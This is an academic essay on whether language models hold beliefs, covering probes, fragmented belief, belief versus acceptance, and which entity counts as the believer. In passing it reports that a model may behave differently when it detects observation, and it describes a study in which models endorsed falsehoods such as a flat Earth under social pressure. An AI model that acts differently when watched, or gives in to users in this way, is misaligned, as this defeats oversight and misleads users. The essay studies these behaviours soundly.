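1. A belief is a single inner state that takes the same form whenever the believer uses it.
2. In language models, the state that carries a given content takes different forms in different wordings, contexts and tasks.
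3. So the models don't have the belief.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are doubtful.

### One belief, many realisations

Multiple realisation is the idea that very different physical systems can be in the same mental state. McGrath and Russin (2024) explain it with chess in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*. People play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand and on computers, so a piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, not because of its shape or material. Functionalists reject the first premise on these grounds. If a belief is whatever plays a certain role, several patterns of activation could play it.

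The chess example compares different sets, but the argument is about one network at different times. If the pawns changed shape during a game, the players would need some way to keep recognising them. Likewise, if two different patterns of activation both lead a model to say that Paris is in France and to plan journeys accordingly, something has to explain why they have the same effects.

There are two obvious explanations. Later layers might convert both patterns into a common form, in which case the model does have a single inner state, but in a later layer. Or each pattern might have its own route to the same outputs. Training would then have produced the matching effects separately, and those effects could differ on any task that training didn't cover. A researcher could test this by patching activations from the French sentence into a run on an English one, layer by layer. If there is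 a common form, the patch should work without rotation from some layer onward.

McGrath and Russin add that multiple realisation doesn't make the study of internals pointless. Someone who watched chess without knowing the rules could learn a lot from noticing that the front-row pieces look alike. A chess set made of coconuts might lack this clue, but the clue is still good evidence where it exists. Likewise, if a probe finds a truth direction that works across many encodings, that is good evidence of a belief, while failing to find one is only weak evidence against it.

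### Who needs uniformity?

Herrmann and Levinstein defend their uniformity criterion on practical grounds, so it supports the first premise less than it seems to. If every new kind of sentence required a new probe, researchers would need known answers to train it, and the method would be useless for questions that nobody can answer yet. They accept that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though it would not have a single representation of truth. On this reasoning, scattered encodings show that our probes can't read the belief, but they don't show that the belief doesn't exist.

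They also expect better methods to recover some uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically more complex sentences work better at later layers. A model might judge A, then B, and only then "A and B". A theory of which layer to read for each sentence would provide a single decoding scheme, even though the readings came from different layers. Negation could be handled similarly, by reading the activations only after the model has applied the "not".

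A belief may have more than one internal encoding, but a scheme with a separate rule for every sentence would be as uninformative as the unrestricted maps that can match any algorithm to any network. Researchers should derive the rule for where to look from some kinds of sentence, and it should then work unchanged on others.

### How much does the encoding change?

Some version of the second premise is trivially true, since different inputs almost always produce different activations. The premise matters only if the part of the activations that carries the content also changes. In the middle layers of several models, a general truth direction separated true from false statements in both affirmative and negated forms. But when researchers embedded a statement in a question, the truth direction rotated by almost 90 degrees.

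Some evidence also suggests that a belief can have one source with many effects. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training a model on the immediate reactions that would stem from one core belief. The idea comes from Beck's cognitive model, a psychotherapy theory that a person's reactions at different levels of thought express a common source. The training changed much more than those reactions. The shift was specific to the belief and carried over to other roles, and in two of three domains the belief also predicted behaviour outside the paper's inventory of questions. A direction estimated at one level of thought carried the belief to the other levels.

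A shared inner cause would produce that result. However, the researchers instilled these beliefs through a particular kind of training, so the result doesn't show that a model holds ordinary geographical facts in the same way. The second premise is probably true of some beliefs and some changes of encoding, but that isn't enough to conclude that models lack beliefs in general.

### Fragmented belief

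Even if both the activations and the behaviour differ between contexts, the model could still have beliefs, though they would guide only part of what it does. Philosophers call such beliefs fragmented.

Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but immediately says yes when asked whether the name was Gretl. Both questions require the same information. If we say she believes the name was Gretl, we wrongly predict that she can answer the first question, and if we say she doesn't, we wrongly predict that she can't answer the second. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a similar case, in which Jack can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, but can't give her name when he hears the number. GPT-3 shows a similar asymmetry, known as the reversal curse,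 in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

| Believer | Question that succeeds | Question that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lucille | Was the youngest child's name Gretl? | What was the youngest child's name? |
| Jack | Where does Beatrice Ogden live? | Who lives in 23-H? |
| GPT-3, trained on names followed by descriptions | Given the name, what is the description? (50% correct) | Given the description, what is the name? (0% correct) |

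Elga and Rayo propose describing such a believer with an access table, which lists the information available to the believer in each kind of situation. To predict an action, we look up the row for the current situation and work out which action would best satisfy the believer's desires given the information in that row. They leave open how the brain or machine produces this pattern of access, so two believers with nothing in common internally could have the same table.

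Fragmentation can also explain how someone holds contradictory beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. Egan points out that a person like this uses one consistent map on the street and another on the train, so they don't behave as if Princeton had an impossible layout. Egan therefore compares a person's beliefs to an atlas, with different maps used in different situations.

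If a language model uses different encodings of a belief to guide different actions, a probe can read one encoding accurately and still predict the wrong action because another encoding guides that action. Researchers nearly always apply truth probes to complete statements, which is like asking someone whether a name was Gretl instead of asking what the name was. The probes should therefore predict yes-or-no answers better than answers to open questions. If readings from two contexts conflict, we should use each one to predict behaviour in its own context.

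Context alone may not be enough to identify which set of beliefs is guiding a behaviour. Egan describes a chess player who plays expertly while giving terrible advice to people at the next board. Different sets of beliefs guide the player's moves and advice at the same time. The models whose bets agreed with one another but not with their stated confidence might be like this player. If so, a reading of a model's internals taken while it states its confidence could predict its bets poorly, even about the same event.

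Fragmentation can be made to fit any behaviour if the access table has a separate row for every prompt, because the table then only lists what the model does. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture the believer's behaviour but coarse enough to describe it systematically. A row for "asked in Persian" is informative if it predicts answers about hundreds of facts, whereas a row for one question about Einstein only records the answer to that question.

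Separate maps may also be too simple an explanation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate. The player has the information needed to find the move but fails to access it. Schwarz finds fragmentation, the view that information is divided among separate stores, a promising but crude account of such failures. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes this view from one on which access depends on how a thinker processes representations. The distinction matters for models that can read a map of a grid but choose bad moves when they have to act immediately. These models may have all the information in one place and need more steps to use it. Extra reasoning should then help reliably, whereas with separate stores it should help only when it happens to produce the right cue.

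### Belief or acceptance?

A reading could also come from a state that guides action without being a belief. For example, a traveller who thinks their first flight will probably be on time might still take for granted, when planning, that it will be late, and book a later connection. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, calls this attitude acceptance. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another. Acceptance is more than pretence or supposition, because the traveller acts on it.

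Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't tell acceptance from belief. Acceptances also influence what a system does, occur in many domains and have to be fairly coherent, so they could meet much the same criteria as beliefs. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake, so distinguishing them requires changing the evidence and the stakes and observing what happens. A probe trained on labelled statements shows only that the activations correlate with the labels. Friedman and Duede think probes would miss fragmented beliefs for the same reason.

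They want researchers to start with behaviour under many different prompts, instructions, tools and conversation lengths, and look inside the model afterwards. They base this approach on a critique of neuroscience that discusses weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. They only realised that prey produce much narrower signals after watching the fish hunt. When they applied those narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

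Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access" to the models. This is a reason to start with a model's internals when looking for its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly argue that we can learn a person's degree of belief by offering bets, but a model can't receive the winnings and may not care about money. However, we can record and edit every activation in the model.

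Researchers can read the numbers inside a model exactly and still not know what they mean. For example, in Jayabahu's game, researchers could tell whether a probe had found the truth or the prescribed answer only from trials where the model was supposed to lie. This supports Friedman and Duede's demand for varied contexts.

Behavioural evidence is also less scarce than it was when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024, because models now act as agents with tools. Researchers can reset a model to the same state and give it a thousand versions of the same choice, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein list easy resetting among the advantages we have in interpreting models, and it helps researchers study behaviour at least as much as internals.

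But Friedman and Duede's objection applies only to how researchers have mostly used probes. Researchers could also vary the stakes while applying a probe. Behavioural evidence alone is not enough either. As Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, so even a wide range of tests could miss what it does elsewhere. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires.

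Smolin and Wilder's experiment is close to the behavioural test that Friedman and Duede want. They varied the payoffs while keeping each patient's description fixed, and one number per patient predicted most of the decisions capable models made. This looks more like belief than an acceptance that changes with the stakes. However, the constants fitted for each type of decision could have absorbed a shift that was the same for every patient.

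A probe could make the test more precise. Suppose it shows that a model gives a patient a 25% chance of kidney disease, and the researcher then makes a missed case more harmful, until screening becomes the better choice. If the reading stays at 25% while the decision changes, the probe is tracking something that behaves like a belief. If the reading rises with the harm, the probe is tracking what the model takes as settled for this decision. The researcher could then hold the harm fixed and add a laboratory result, which should change the reading if the probe is tracking a belief.

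### Whose belief is it?

The first premise requires one believer to have one inner state, so we can't apply it without deciding what counts as one believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares four candidates. The first is the model itself, the network with its particular weights. The second is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of hardware. The other two involve personas, which are stable characters that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. The third candidate is a persona within one conversation, and the fourth is the machinery behind that persona wherever it is active.

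The choice affects how we describe a conflict between readings.

| Believer | The reading reverses during a conversation | Two conversations give opposite readings |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer is inconsistent | One believer is inconsistent |
| A virtual instance | One believer changes its mind | Two believers disagree |
| A persona within one instance | A new believer takes over, if the persona has changed | Two believers disagree |
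| A persona across all instances | A new believer takes over, if the persona has changed | One believer has had different experiences, if the persona is the same |

Beckmann and Butlin think the last three are all serious candidates. The case for the virtual instance is based on attention. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a conversation, it can draw on the previous 100 through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 separate links. These links carry information about facts and plans from earlier tokens to later ones, and nothing comparable connects two conversations.

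The case for personas is that one conversation can contain two different sets of beliefs and values. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to describe itself as conscious. They then altered its stored activations by about 15% along a direction associated with the assistant persona, only at the model's own earlier turns, and left the text unchanged. When they asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a language model. So a persona seems to persist partly through activations from earlier turns, though Beckmann and Butlin describe the experiment as preliminary.

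Beckmann and Butlin take Lampinen and colleagues' reversals as evidence that the truth direction depends on the persona. That is possible, but the probe may instead have tracked the expected answer. Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a historical character leaves truth readings mostly unchanged, which Beckmann and Butlin explain by treating such roles as shallower than personas.

We can make predictions without deciding which proposal is right, but we do have to say where an attribution applies. Suppose one user convincingly tells a model the result of an election held after its training data end, and another user, in a separate conversation, tells it the opposite result. Each instance of the model may form its own belief about who won. A probe could read each belief correctly, but neither reading would help predict the model's behaviour in the other conversation. Both instances rely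 on the same weights for a fact the model learned in training, so we can reasonably expect a reading of that belief in one conversation to hold in the other, unless something in either conversation interferes.

### Core beliefs under pressure

Some beliefs ought to be hard to dislodge in any conversation because so much else depends on them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested five candidates: that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

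Each conversation began with a falsehood, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The user then pressed the model without offering evidence about the claim. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, exploited the model's earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing.

Every model eventually gave in. Appeals to the relationship were enough for the older ones, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted those appeals but gave in to philosophical doubts or to criticism of how they argued. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five beliefs didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions.

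By their lenient criterion, a model gave way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in at least one of five runs. They don't report how often models gave way, and they didn't test people in the same conversations. The results therefore show that the models' stated positions can change under pressure, but not that they change easily.

It is also unclear whether any belief changed. An appeal to friendship is a practical reason to go along with a claim, not evidence for it, so a model that yields to one may have accepted the claim without believing it. The prompts specified sincere agreement rather than mere accommodation, but the model may not have complied. The doubts about knowledge are different because they are at least presented as reasons for being less sure.

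After agreeing that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o also explained that distant ships fade into the haze instead of dipping below the horizon. This could reflect a new belief that guides the rest of the conversation, but as Sokol and colleagues recognise, a model that was only supposing the Earth to be flat could write the same thing. The weights didn't change, and the model rejected the falsehood again at the start of each new conversation, so any loss of belief was limited to the instance in that conversation.

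A better test would give the model a task after it gives in to the user, such as writing a program that calculates the flight distance between Sydney and Santiago. If it uses the formula for a sphere, it is still relying on the belief that the Earth is round, whatever it has just said. Sokol and colleagues suggest probing the model's internal representations when it gives in. This would help only if the true answer and the answer the user wants differed in the probe's training data.
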